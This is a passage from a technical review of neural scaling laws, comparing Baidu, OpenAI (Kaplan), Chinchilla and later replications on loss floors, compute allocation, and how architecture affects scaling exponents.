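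| Compute (operations) | Loss, characters | Loss, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.268 | 1.064 |
| 10^20 | 1.052 | 0.946 |
| 2 × 10^21 | 0.903 | 0.848 |

From the first row to the last, the slope is 0.064 for characters and 0.043 for tokens. These are compute exponents, so they are not comparable with 0.094 and 0.095. But switching from tokens to characters can make the slope about one and a half times as steep, as it does here. Baidu's exponents for characters and words differ by a similar factor. A character model trained on OpenAI's text might therefore have had an exponent well above 0.095.

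Even which of the two exponents is larger depends on the formula. In the fits with a floor, Marathe and colleagues found 0.50 for tokens and 0.37 for bytes, which in English are nearly the same as characters. Baidu's character models also processed at most 150 characters at a time, or about 35 of OpenAI's tokens. OpenAI's exponent is more comparable to the one for Baidu's word models, despite their reduced vocabulary, because most tokens are whole words or large parts of them.

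### The disagreement over model size

Baidu had found that training data must grow faster than model size. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI noted that their own results disagreed: they found that the training data could grow more slowly, in proportion to model size to the power 0.74.

| Study | Data needed for ten times the parameters | Parameters needed for ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu, word models | 28 times | 4.9 times |
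| OpenAI | 5.5 times | 22 times |

With a fixed collection of text, a developer following these rules would train models of very different sizes. The rules also describe somewhat different quantities. Baidu's rule gives the best-fit size for each training set. In OpenAI's formula, as in the image formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues, a larger network always does at least slightly better, so there is no best-fit size. The 0.74 describes how much data is needed to keep the overfitting penalty below about 0.02, which is how much the loss varies between runs with different random starting points.

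Regularization could have affected both Baidu's 2017 results and OpenAI's 2020 results. Baidu removed it, while OpenAI used the same amount of dropout throughout and warned that better regularization might change its findings.

The two teams also counted parameters differently. Baidu included the embeddings in its totals, and OpenAI left them out. Embeddings grow in proportion to the network's width, while the recurrent layers grow with its square. The 2019 paper by Hestness and colleagues gives formulas for both parts. For a two-layer LSTM over Baidu's range of data, the formulas imply that the parameters outside the embeddings and the output layer grew roughly as the data to the power 0.9, compared with 0.68 for the total. Counting Baidu's parameters in OpenAI's way would therefore reduce the disagreement but not remove it.

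For compute-optimal training, OpenAI recommended even less data than either rule gives, about 2.3 times as much for ten times the parameters. Later experiments supported increasing data and model size at about the same rate, which is between Baidu's rule and OpenAI's.

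## 2022 to 2024: the loss floor and the split between model size and data

Kaplan and colleagues found that their laws for data and compute contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days (about 10^24 operations). This happens because, under their rule for compute-optimal training, data grows only as compute to the power 0.27. Loss falls with data at an exponent of 0.095, so that much data can lower the loss only at an exponent of 0.27 × 0.095, or 0.026, in compute. The loss they predicted directly from compute falls about twice as fast, at 0.050, so it must eventually drop below what the data allows. The table shows this calculation using their published constants.

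| Compute (petaflop-days) | Loss predicted from compute | Lowest loss the data allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 1.49 |

Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that the crossing point marks the best performance transformers can reach. To illustrate how the curve might level off, they imagined adding random tokens to every text. This would raise the loss by a constant that no model could remove, and the distance from that constant would measure progress better than the loss itself. The same reasoning underlies a loss floor, but they did not fit one.

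### Chinchilla: three ways to split a budget

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind measured the split between model size and data again in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the compute-optimal split in three ways.

The first estimate came from training each size of model for four different lengths of time and finding the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The second came from training models of many sizes on each of nine fixed compute budgets. Within each budget, a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little text both did worse than a model of intermediate size, and the lowest point on the curve of loss against model size gave the best size. The third came from a formula fitted to the final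 losses of all the runs.

| Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest point of all training runs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| OpenAI (2020) | 0.73 | 0.27 |

With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make both the model and the training set about 3.2 times as large. Under OpenAI's rule, the developer would use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. Equal growth also nearly removes the contradiction in OpenAI's laws. If data grows as compute to the power 0.5, the data law allows loss to fall with compute at an exponent of 0.048, almost the same as the 0.050 in the compute law.

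DeepMind tested the new rule on the compute budget of its earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. It also had a lower loss on every part of a large, varied text collection, but because some of that text might have been in Chinchilla's larger training set, Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on the exam questions and similar tasks. They had only these two runs at full scale. The best model size also seemed to grow more slowly at their highest compute budgets, so even the new rule may recommend models that are too large.

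### The formula and its floor

The fitted formula is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.339 + 410.7 / D^0.285

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the constant, 1.69, as the entropy of the text. The formula has the same form as the sum at the heart of the 2019 formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues, a power law in each quantity plus a floor.

| Model | Floor | Model term | Data term | Loss |
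|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |

Gopher's loss came mostly from too little data. Total loss falls by only 2 percent between the two models, but reducible loss falls by 17 percent.

The formula also gives the allocation. At the best split, moving a little compute from data to parameters raises one term exactly as much as it lowers the other. With compute proportional to N × D, the best model size then grows as compute to the power

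data exponent / (model exponent + data exponent)

which is 0.285/0.624, or 0.46. The allocation depends on the two exponents being nearly equal, and the floor drops out of the calculation. An error in fitting the floor still matters, because it changes the exponents fitted alongside it.

### A replication changes the constants

The third method's result differed from those of the other two more than it seemed to. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), the third method's formula implies about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas DeepMind had used 20, in line with the first two methods. The replication team, at the research group Epoch AI, did not have the original losses, so they recovered 240 data points from the position and color of the dots in one of DeepMind's graphs and fitted the same formula again.

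| Constant | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for model size | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Resulting exponent for the allocation | 0.46 | 0.51 |

For the Gopher budget, the original constants give an optimal size of 40 billion parameters and the new ones about 72 billion, which is almost exactly the size of Chinchilla. The refit leaves out five runs that used very little data for their model size, but the original constants still fit poorly when those runs are included.

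One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the cause. The fitting software had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so the numbers it was minimizing were very small and it stopped too early. The same fault produced a confidence interval for the allocation exponent of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would need about 600,000 training runs. The published paper also rounds the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

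The replication therefore strengthened the practical advice but changed the data exponent by more than a quarter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the split between model size and data holds up when the analysis changes. These results give less support for comparing the exponent itself with a measurement from 2017.

### Why OpenAI's allocation was wrong

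Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. OpenAI had lowered the learning rate gradually over a long run of fixed length, and used the losses partway through as the results for shorter runs. A model stopped early still has a high learning rate, so its loss is higher than if the whole schedule had been planned for that length. This makes training on less data look worse than it is. Two papers from June 2024 found that the schedule matters little and that other factors are the main causes.

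Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the error to OpenAI's decision to leave the embeddings out of its parameter counts, which distorted the sizes of small models. For Chinchilla's family of models, the relation is roughly

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N now excludes the embeddings. A model with a million parameters by OpenAI's count has 5.7 million in total, while one with a billion has 1.05 billion. Between these two models, OpenAI's count grows 1,000-fold and the total only about 180-fold. The first count makes the best model size appear to grow much faster with compute.

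Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes OpenAI had used, then analyzed them with OpenAI's parameter count, which leaves out the embeddings. The exponent for model size was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They then trained five tiny transformers, with up to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

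In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's result, then corrected one thing at a time. They worked at about OpenAI's scale, with over 900 training runs and models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They started from OpenAI's uncorrected exponent of 0.88, which OpenAI had lowered to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size.

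| Set-up | Exponent, text linked from Reddit | Exponent, general web text |
|---|---|---|
| Close to OpenAI's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate schedule matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuned settings for each model size, constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

OpenAI left out the compute used by the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. That layer accounts for about 10 percent of total compute in the larger models but about 90 percent in the smallest. OpenAI's warmup, the opening stretch of training when the learning rate rises from near zero, also lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens, more than many small models needed in total. These models had to train longer than they should have to get past it, so the best amount of data came out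 too high for small models and then seemed to grow slowly.

Both problems matter less in larger models, where the last layer is a small part of the computation and the warmup is a small part of the run. OpenAI's measurements accurately described small models trained in a particular way, and they fell on a clean straight line. The line failed as a forecast for larger models because its slope came partly from these problems. Baidu's engineers had worried about the opposite case, in which large models were badly tuned and drifted above the line.

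### Which earlier result was nearest?

For Baidu's word models, the best-fit model size grew as data to the power 0.69, and compute grew as data to the power 1.69. Model size therefore grew as compute to the power 0.69/1.69, or 0.41. Rosenfeld and colleagues derived an allocation for Wikipedia text in 2019 that corresponds to an exponent of 0.57.

| Source | Exponent for model size | Parameters for 1,000 times the compute | Data for 1,000 times the compute |
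|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, word models (2017) | 0.41 | 17 times | 60 times |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) | 0.57 | 51 times | 20 times |
| OpenAI (2020) | 0.73 | 155 times | 6.5 times |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 0.50 | 32 times | 32 times |

Both older results were closer to Chinchilla's than OpenAI's was. The comparison does not depend on choosing Baidu's word models, because the seven exponents for model size that Baidu published for text, images, translation and speech all convert to values between 0.35 and 0.48.

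The comparison with Baidu is only suggestive, because the two rules could have similar exponents for unrelated reasons. Baidu chose the best model for each dataset without counting compute. Its networks had no regularization, so they overfitted beyond a certain size, and the best-fit size marks where that began. Chinchilla's formula, like the earlier joint formulas, has no best-fit size for a given training set. The two kinds of rule gave different exponents in OpenAI's paper. Its rule for avoiding overfitting, converted in the same way, gives 0.57, whereas its direct measurement gave 0.73. Some of that gap comes from the errors that the 2024 papers identified.

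A developer also needs to know the actual model and dataset sizes, and Baidu's work would have been less helpful for that. Its 2019 projection for word models paired 77 billion words with 23.8 billion parameters, about 3 words per parameter. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 14 words. GPT-3, which followed OpenAI's rule, used fewer than 2 tokens per parameter. For a model of its size, Hoffmann and colleagues recommend 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as GPT-3 used.

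### How a floor flattens the slope

Chinchilla's exponent for data, 0.28 in the original fit and 0.37 in the refit, is about three to four times OpenAI's 0.095, but most of the difference could come from the loss floor. On logarithmic axes, the apparent slope of a curve with a floor is its exponent multiplied by the share of the loss above the floor. At a loss of 2.5, Chinchilla's original floor of 1.69 leaves 0.81 above it, so the apparent slope is 0.28 × 0.81/2.5, or 0.09. The refitted constants give 0.10, so OpenAI's 0.095 lies between the two.

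The match is less exact than it looks, because the calculated slope depends on the loss at which one calculates it. OpenAI's fitted line runs from a loss of about 4.0 on its smallest training set to 2.1 on its largest. With the original Chinchilla constants, the apparent slope would fall from 0.16 to 0.05 over that range. Kaplan and colleagues should have seen a bend in the line, but they saw none. The loss floor may have been lower for OpenAI's text. OpenAI's model could also train on a small dataset many times, while DeepMind never repeated text in training. A floor could account for a slope as shallow as 0.095, but OpenAI's learning curve does not show that it did.

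The evidence is better for compute. OpenAI's uncorrected exponent was 0.057, against 0.155 to 0.178 for Chinchilla's reducible loss. Pearce and Song fitted a straight line to their artificial curves for small models, counting compute as OpenAI did, and got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. They found that the line fits the points well even though the underlying curves have a floor, but that counting all the compute makes the bend visible.

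Porian and colleagues noticed a similar coincidence in real runs. OpenAI's long warmup and large batches raised the losses of small models, while leaving the last layer out of the count understated their compute. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the loss curves from the uncorrected and fully corrected set-ups are almost the same. The corrected losses fit a power law with a floor and an exponent of about 0.1, which also correctly predicted the loss of a larger model.

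### Is the gap between language and images a floor effect?

Baidu's 2017 cross-entropy exponents were 0.066 for word-level language modeling and 0.350 for image classification, and its exponent for speech recognition errors was 0.299. The team fitted a loss floor only in the translation experiments with networks of fixed size. A floor could explain some of the gap between the language exponent and the other two if it made up a larger share of the loss for language.

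Chinchilla's floor gives a rough idea of how much. It is 1.69 to 1.82 nats per token, or about 2.4 to 2.5 nats per word at 1.4 tokens per word, the ratio for OpenAI's text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates the floor at 0.593 bits per byte by extrapolating the losses of published models. At six bytes per word, that is also about 2.5 nats per word. The table shows how different floors would change Baidu's line for words. The last column extends each curve to ten times Baidu's largest training set.

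| Assumed floor per word | Exponent | Loss at 3.1 billion words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 | 0.16 | 3.25 |
| 3.0 | 0.23 | 3.34 |
| 3.3 | 0.33 | 3.43 |

With a floor of 2.5, the exponent for images is about twice the exponent for words instead of five times. Baidu's own floor could have been higher, because Baidu shuffled its sentences and so gave the models little context, or lower, because it replaced rare words with a single symbol. But images and speech have floors too, and allowing for them also raises their exponents. Adding a floor to Baidu's 2015 speech curve, for example, raised its exponent from 0.27 to 0.46. So a floor probably explains much of why the exponent for words was as low as 0.066, but less of why language improved so much more slowly than speech and images.

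Longer learning curves would help to settle this. The predictions in the table for only ten times more text of the same kind range from 3.08 to 3.43, a spread far larger than the usual variation between runs. The test would require searching for the best model at every training-set size, with equal effort at each, and doing the same for images and speech.

A test that takes less compute could rule out the highest estimates of the floor. Any loss that a model reaches is an upper limit on the floor, so a strong current model, adapted to Baidu's shuffled sentences and small vocabulary, would provide a limit for that text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* uses this kind of limit. The best model it tested, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638 bits per byte, so the floor for the text used in that test is below this value. The lower value of 0.593 is still an extrapolation.

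*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) tested how the assumed loss floor affects the compute exponents fitted to models trained on images and text. Lowering the floor lowered every exponent. With almost no floor, the exponent for the multimodal task (0.144) was still about twice the exponent for text (0.073). That gap is much smaller than the one in Baidu's data exponents, but a difference between the tasks' actual floors would distort the comparison most when the fit assumes almost no floor.

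### The same runs, different exponents

The choice of formula can change the exponent fitted to the same measurements. Barkeshli and colleagues nearly doubled the exponent for the Pythia models by refitting them with a floor. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. They fitted the loss as the sum of two power laws of compute and a floor shared by all the optimizers they compared, so no single exponent describes their curves. The table compares studies that used a single power law.

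| Runs | Compute exponent without a floor | Compute exponent with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.050 to 0.057 | not fitted |
| Chinchilla, original constants | 0.066 (simulated) | 0.155 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.069 (simulated) | 0.178 |
| Porian and colleagues | not given | about 0.1 |

The exponents fitted without a floor are more consistent. They describe how steep the curve is over the measured range, and the simulated runs covered the same range of model sizes as OpenAI's. An exponent fitted with a floor also depends on where the curve will level off, which no team has observed. Barkeshli and colleagues note that subtracting the floor to get a straight line requires a very accurate value for it, especially at low losses, and that this value usually comes from the same fit. They expect that the exponent of 0.07 for model size that OpenAI published later in 2020 would also change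 almost twofold with a floor. This uncertainty makes theories hard to test. *Neural Scaling Universality*, which argues for a data exponent of one third, counts both 0.28 and 0.37 as support.

Scaling formulas also differ in how they combine model size and data. Chinchilla's formula adds their effects, while OpenAI's lets the effect of each depend on the other. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two approaches. When fitted to a full grid of runs from one collection of language models, its forecasts for the most distant runs were only slightly better than Chinchilla's. When fitted to a smaller, L-shaped selection of the same runs, its error was about a sixth of Chinchilla's. The choice of formula therefore matters more when a developer has few test runs.

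It is also uncertain whether the constant in these fits is the entropy of text. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) divide the loss into three parts. One part depends only on how highly the model ranks the correct token, and the other two depend on how it spreads probability across the ranks. In 32 models, only the ranking part reliably fell as a power law of model size. As it shrinks, the other parts make up more of the loss, so the curve would flatten even if the text set no limit. The evidence is modest, because across all the models the ranking part fits a power law only slightly better than the whole loss does, and the models come from three families.

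Many papers omit the details readers need to check for such problems. Of the 51 scaling papers Li and colleagues surveyed, 15 do not explain the method for counting parameters or compute, which was the main source of OpenAI's error. Another 23 do not describe the method for optimizing the fit, which was the source of Chinchilla's error.

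## 2020 to 2025: whether architecture changes the slope

Baidu claimed in 2017 that a better architecture lowers the learning curve without making it steeper, but its evidence came from a few recurrent networks. If the claim fails for bigger changes, researchers who rely on small runs can pick the wrong architecture, or pick the right one and badly misjudge how much it will save at larger scale. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer was such a change, and three teams measured its effect.

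### LSTMs against transformers

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same web pages as their transformers, with the same 1,024-token context, and compared networks with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but they stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers kept improving to the end. Larger transformers also made better use of the context than smaller ones, so their lead over the LSTMs grew with size.

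The same paper has good evidence for Baidu's view, but only among transformers. A transformer with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) reported a similar result for LSTMs in speech. It used up to 23,000 hours of voice commands and questions recorded in people's homes. The recordings didn't need transcripts because the networks learned to predict the next moments of sound from the preceding ones. Both architectures had the same loss floor, but the loss above it fell with compute at an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. Halving that reducible loss takes 64 times the compute for an LSTM and 34 times for a transformer, so the LSTM's disadvantage nearly doubles with every halving.

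At small sizes, though, the LSTMs performed better, so a team that had tested only small networks would have chosen them. Droppo and Elibol expected the transformer to eventually overtake them if the trends continued.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on web text at MIT. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

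### Where the two lines cross

The MIT team's fitted lines make it possible to calculate where the LSTM and the transformer would be equally good. With a floor of 1.9 and C for compute in operations, the lines are

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer has the larger coefficient, so it starts out worse, and the larger exponent, so it catches up. The losses are equal when

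C^0.026 = 86.2 / 39.7 = 2.17

which gives C = 2.17^(1/0.026), or about 9 × 10^12 operations. The last column of the table shows how many times more compute the LSTM uses than a transformer that reaches the same loss.

| Compute (operations) | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | LSTM's compute relative to an equally good transformer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 8.13 | 8.50 | 0.5 times |
| 10^13 | 7.24 | 7.23 | equal |
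| 10^16 | 5.26 | 4.70 | 7 times |
| 10^17 | 4.78 | 4.16 | 14 times |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 2.68 | 340 times |

Only the rows for 10^16 and 10^17 are within the range of the fit. The crossing point is about a thousand times below that range, where even the smallest network, with 1.6 million parameters, could train on only about a million tokens. The power law may well not hold there, so the crossing point is not evidence that LSTMs ever outperform transformers on language. A team that compared the two at 10^16 operations would have picked the transformer, but would have been wrong to assume that its sevenfold advantage was permanent.

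Whether architecture changes the slope affects estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Extrapolating their results to 2023 budgets of about 10^22 operations gives a 3,360-fold gain, mostly from replacing the LSTM. But that figure depends heavily on the gap between the exponents. If the gap were a quarter smaller, the gain would be 485-fold, and if it were a quarter larger, the gain would be about 36,000-fold.

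### How solid is the LSTM result?

The comparison may favor transformers, because researchers have spent years tuning them and have mostly stopped tuning LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT searched for the best learning rate for each architecture separately, at 11 network widths, but took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 recipe. Removing the dropout recommended in that recipe lowered a small LSTM's loss on web text from 6.5 to 5.9, a drop about as large as the whole gap between the two architectures at 10^16 operations. The team acknowledges that more thorough tuning could reduce the gap or even change the slope.

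Their LSTMs also had a handicap that OpenAI's did not, because training passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformers could attend to 128. Even 128 tokens is not much longer than the stretch over which OpenAI's LSTMs kept improving, so it is hard to attribute the whole gap to the LSTM's trouble with distant words.

The size of the networks is a bigger worry. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, but 19.3 million of them were in the embedding table, which covered a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens at a width of 384. The network reused that table as its output layer, so about 94 percent of its compute went into that layer and only 6 percent into the LSTM layers. In the largest transformer, which had 29 million parameters, the output layer used a little under half of the compute.

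The output layer, which had also distorted OpenAI's rule for model size, may have made the LSTM's slope too shallow here, because widening a single LSTM layer at this scale mostly enlarges the output layer. Adding more layers would be the natural remedy, but the team's two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size and had a shallower slope. The output layer would take up a smaller share of a much larger LSTM, so extending this line to 10^22 operations is risky.

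The value chosen for the floor matters less than the assumption that both architectures share it. With no floor, the slopes between 10^16 and 10^17 operations would be about 0.042 for the LSTM and 0.053 for the transformer, so the transformer's line would still be steeper. But if the LSTM had its own floor of about 2.8, its exponent would be the same as the transformer's. A separate floor is plausible for a network that can't use distant words, and it would be worse for the LSTM than a shallow slope, since no amount of compute would close the gap.

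Gundlach and colleagues found no sign that the loss floor differs between architectures. When they fitted a floor for each one, all came out close to 1.9. But they capped the fitted values at 2.2, and the losses they measured were still far above that. The shared floor that Droppo and Elibol reported for speech is better evidence that architectures have the same floor.

Three teams found the same direction of effect using different data and training set-ups, so the direction is fairly well established, but the size of the effect in language is not.

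### Translation: three networks, one exponent

The best evidence for Baidu's claim comes from translation. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared three networks with about 300 million parameters each. The first was a standard translation transformer, with an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. The second had an LSTM as its decoder. The third was a decoder-only transformer, which handles both sentences as one text, as GPT models do.

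They trained each network on ten sets of English and German sentence pairs, from 1 million to 512 million pairs, and fitted

loss = a × (1/D + c)^b

where D is the number of pairs in millions and c reflects the limited capacity of a network of fixed size. A single exponent of 0.285 fitted all three.

| Network | a | c |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder transformer | 1.969 | 0.057 |
| Transformer encoder, LSTM decoder | 2.011 | 0.078 |
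| Decoder-only transformer | 1.817 | 0.110 |

When the exponents are equal, a worse network can match a better one by training on a fixed multiple of the data. As long as data is the bottleneck, the network with the LSTM decoder needs (2.011/1.969)^(1/0.285) times as much data as the standard one, or about 8 percent more.

Even with equal exponents, the architecture that does best in small runs may not do best in large ones. The decoder-only network has the lowest a but the highest c, so it leads on small training sets and levels off sooner. With these constants, the encoder-decoder overtakes it at about 9 million sentence pairs. A larger decoder-only network might stay ahead for longer, since limited capacity causes the leveling off.

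Damaging the data barely affected the exponent either. The team replaced a tenth of the characters with random ones, deleted 15 percent of the words, and mismatched a tenth of the sentence pairs, and one exponent of 0.296 fitted both the clean and the noisy data. But back-translation, in which another model produces the source sentences by translating real German text into English, lowered the exponent from 0.27 to about 0.20. With that lower exponent, ten times as much data reduced the loss to 64 percent of its previous value instead of 54 percent. A larger back-translation model lowered the loss curve but didn't restore the exponent.

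The architecture result supports only a narrow claim. Bansal and colleagues showed that one shared exponent fits well, which is an easier test than getting the same exponent from three independent fits, because the fitted constants a and c can absorb small differences in the exponent. The network with the LSTM decoder still used a transformer encoder. The sentence pairs also average only about 54 tokens, counting both languages, which is short enough for an LSTM to perform comparably to a transformer. The test therefore does little to expose the LSTM's main weakness, which is handling long text. Bansal and colleagues write that they don't know whether the finding extends to very different architectures.

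### The slope in data and the slope in compute

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different exponents. Bansal and colleagues, like Baidu, measured how fast loss falls with data. Droppo and Elibol, like the MIT team, compared architectures by how fast loss falls with compute, and OpenAI compared them by how fast it falls with model size.

In Chinchilla's formula, the three exponents are linked. If the developer always chooses the best split,

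compute exponent = (model exponent × data exponent) / (model exponent + data exponent)

An architecture can therefore have a shallower slope in compute but the same slope in data. If an LSTM had the same data exponent as the refitted Chinchilla formula but a compute exponent 72 percent as large, the ratio the MIT team measured, its model exponent would be about 0.20, against 0.348 for the transformer. Enlarging this LSTM would help much less than enlarging a transformer, but once it was large enough, extra data would help just as much.

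That case is hypothetical, but it shows that the translation and language results can both be right. None of the three comparisons of LSTMs with transformers measured a data exponent for both, so Baidu's claim, which was about data, remains untested for the most important change of architecture since 2017. But a developer with a fixed budget needs the compute exponent, and the evidence is against extending Baidu's claim to compute.

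### Changes to the transformer

Most architecture research since 2017 has modified the transformer instead of replacing it. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters to see which modifications scale well. They measured slope as the drop in loss for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Architecture | Main change | Drop in loss per tenfold compute |
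|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | None | 0.54 |
| Universal Transformer | Reuses the same layers several times | 0.50 |
| GLU-Transformer | Adds gates inside each layer | 0.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | Mixes attention with convolutions | 0.44 |
| Lightweight convolutions | Replaces attention with averages over nearby tokens | 0.32 |
| Performer | Approximates attention to save compute | 0.25 |

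Modest changes to the architecture kept the slope fairly close to the standard transformer's, while replacing or approximating attention reduced it by 40 percent or more. The ranking of architectures also changed with model size. The smallest Evolved Transformer had a slightly lower loss than the smallest standard transformer (2.45 against 2.47), but the largest had a higher loss (1.55 against 1.49) despite using more compute.

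Tay and colleagues fitted straight lines to the loss itself, without taking its logarithm or allowing for a floor, so these slopes are not exponents and a network that starts with a low loss tends to get a small one. The Switch Transformer, which uses only part of its network for each token, has a slope of just 0.23, even though it beat the standard transformer at each of the four smaller sizes. A low starting loss doesn't explain why the Performer improved more slowly than the standard transformer, because the Performer started with a higher loss. Going from 224 million to 739 million parameters lowered its loss from 2.23 to 2.16, and the standard transformer's from 1.75 to 1.61. Tay and colleagues also trained models of every size for the same number of steps.

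In the MIT team's other comparisons, small changes also mostly shifted the curve rather than changing its slope. When the team removed four improvements from a modern transformer, to its activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule, the compute exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. Transformers trained with stochastic gradient descent and with a version of Adam also had nearly parallel scaling lines, as Baidu had found for its character models, although the runs with stochastic gradient descent were less stable. The difference of 0.004 still matters over a long enough range, and would nearly double the modern transformer's advantage between 10^16 and 10^22 operations.

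### A redesigned LSTM

If recurrence caused the LSTM's shallow slope, newer recurrent networks should have shallow slopes too. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters to compare transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a whole text in parallel during training. The xLSTM models had lower loss at every compute budget, across a range of almost five orders of magnitude. The study's smallest budgets were larger than the MIT team's largest.

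When the team plotted loss against model size, the compute-optimal models of both kinds fell close to a single line, so a compute-optimal xLSTM reached about the same loss as a compute-optimal transformer of the same size. xLSTM's advantage was that it needed less computation. The computation for attention grows with the square of the context length, while xLSTM's grows in proportion to it, so the same compute budget can train a larger xLSTM. With longer contexts, the compute-optimal transformer shrank considerably, while the compute-optimal xLSTM hardly changed in size.

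In this comparison, tuning may have favored xLSTM over the transformer. Both architectures used a training recipe derived from the one for an earlier xLSTM model, and some of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. A better-tuned transformer might do better. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that all recurrent networks must fall behind, and it suggests that the older LSTM's shallow slope comes from its particular design.

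### Small gains that grow

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, dealt with the tuning problem by working out a separate compute-optimal recipe for each architecture. Their best design is a transformer that gains layers partway through training. At 10^20 operations, a standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss. At 1.2 × 10^21 it needed 1.8 times as much, and they project 2.7 times at 10^25. The 1.2 × 10^21 run used eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and its loss matched the predicted curve.

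This is good evidence that a change within the transformer family can alter the slope, although the confirmed forecast covers less than one order of magnitude. The effect is also much weaker than the one the MIT team measured for LSTMs. With each tenfold increase in compute, the advantage in Chen and colleagues' projection grows by about 12 percent, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles.

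The architecture with the steeper slope can depend on the data. In *Coupled Scaling*, convolutional networks scaled faster than transformers on artificial languages with a nested structure. Convolutional layers combine neighboring symbols into larger and larger groups, much as those languages do. But on the web text that Tay and colleagues used, convolutions scaled worse than attention.

Researchers still often assume equal exponents for convenience. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) does so explicitly when calculating how much compute a new architecture saves, so its estimated saving is the same at every loss. If the exponents differed by as little as they did in Chen and colleagues' experiments, that estimate would be off by a factor of about 1.7 after a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

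## 2021 to 2026: speech, translation and image recognition measured again

Baidu's 2017 curves for speech, translation and images came from networks each trained from scratch on random subsets of a single dataset. Since 2021, most researchers in these fields have instead mixed many data sources, started from pretrained networks and tested on separate benchmarks. Error still tends to fall roughly as a power law, but most of the new exponents measure something different from Baidu's, so only a few are useful checks on the old ones.

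The new studies also found cases where the scaling trends stop holding. Adding more data of the same kind can stop helping, error rates can approach a floor, and loss can keep falling without giving users better results.

### Speech: more hours of the same recordings

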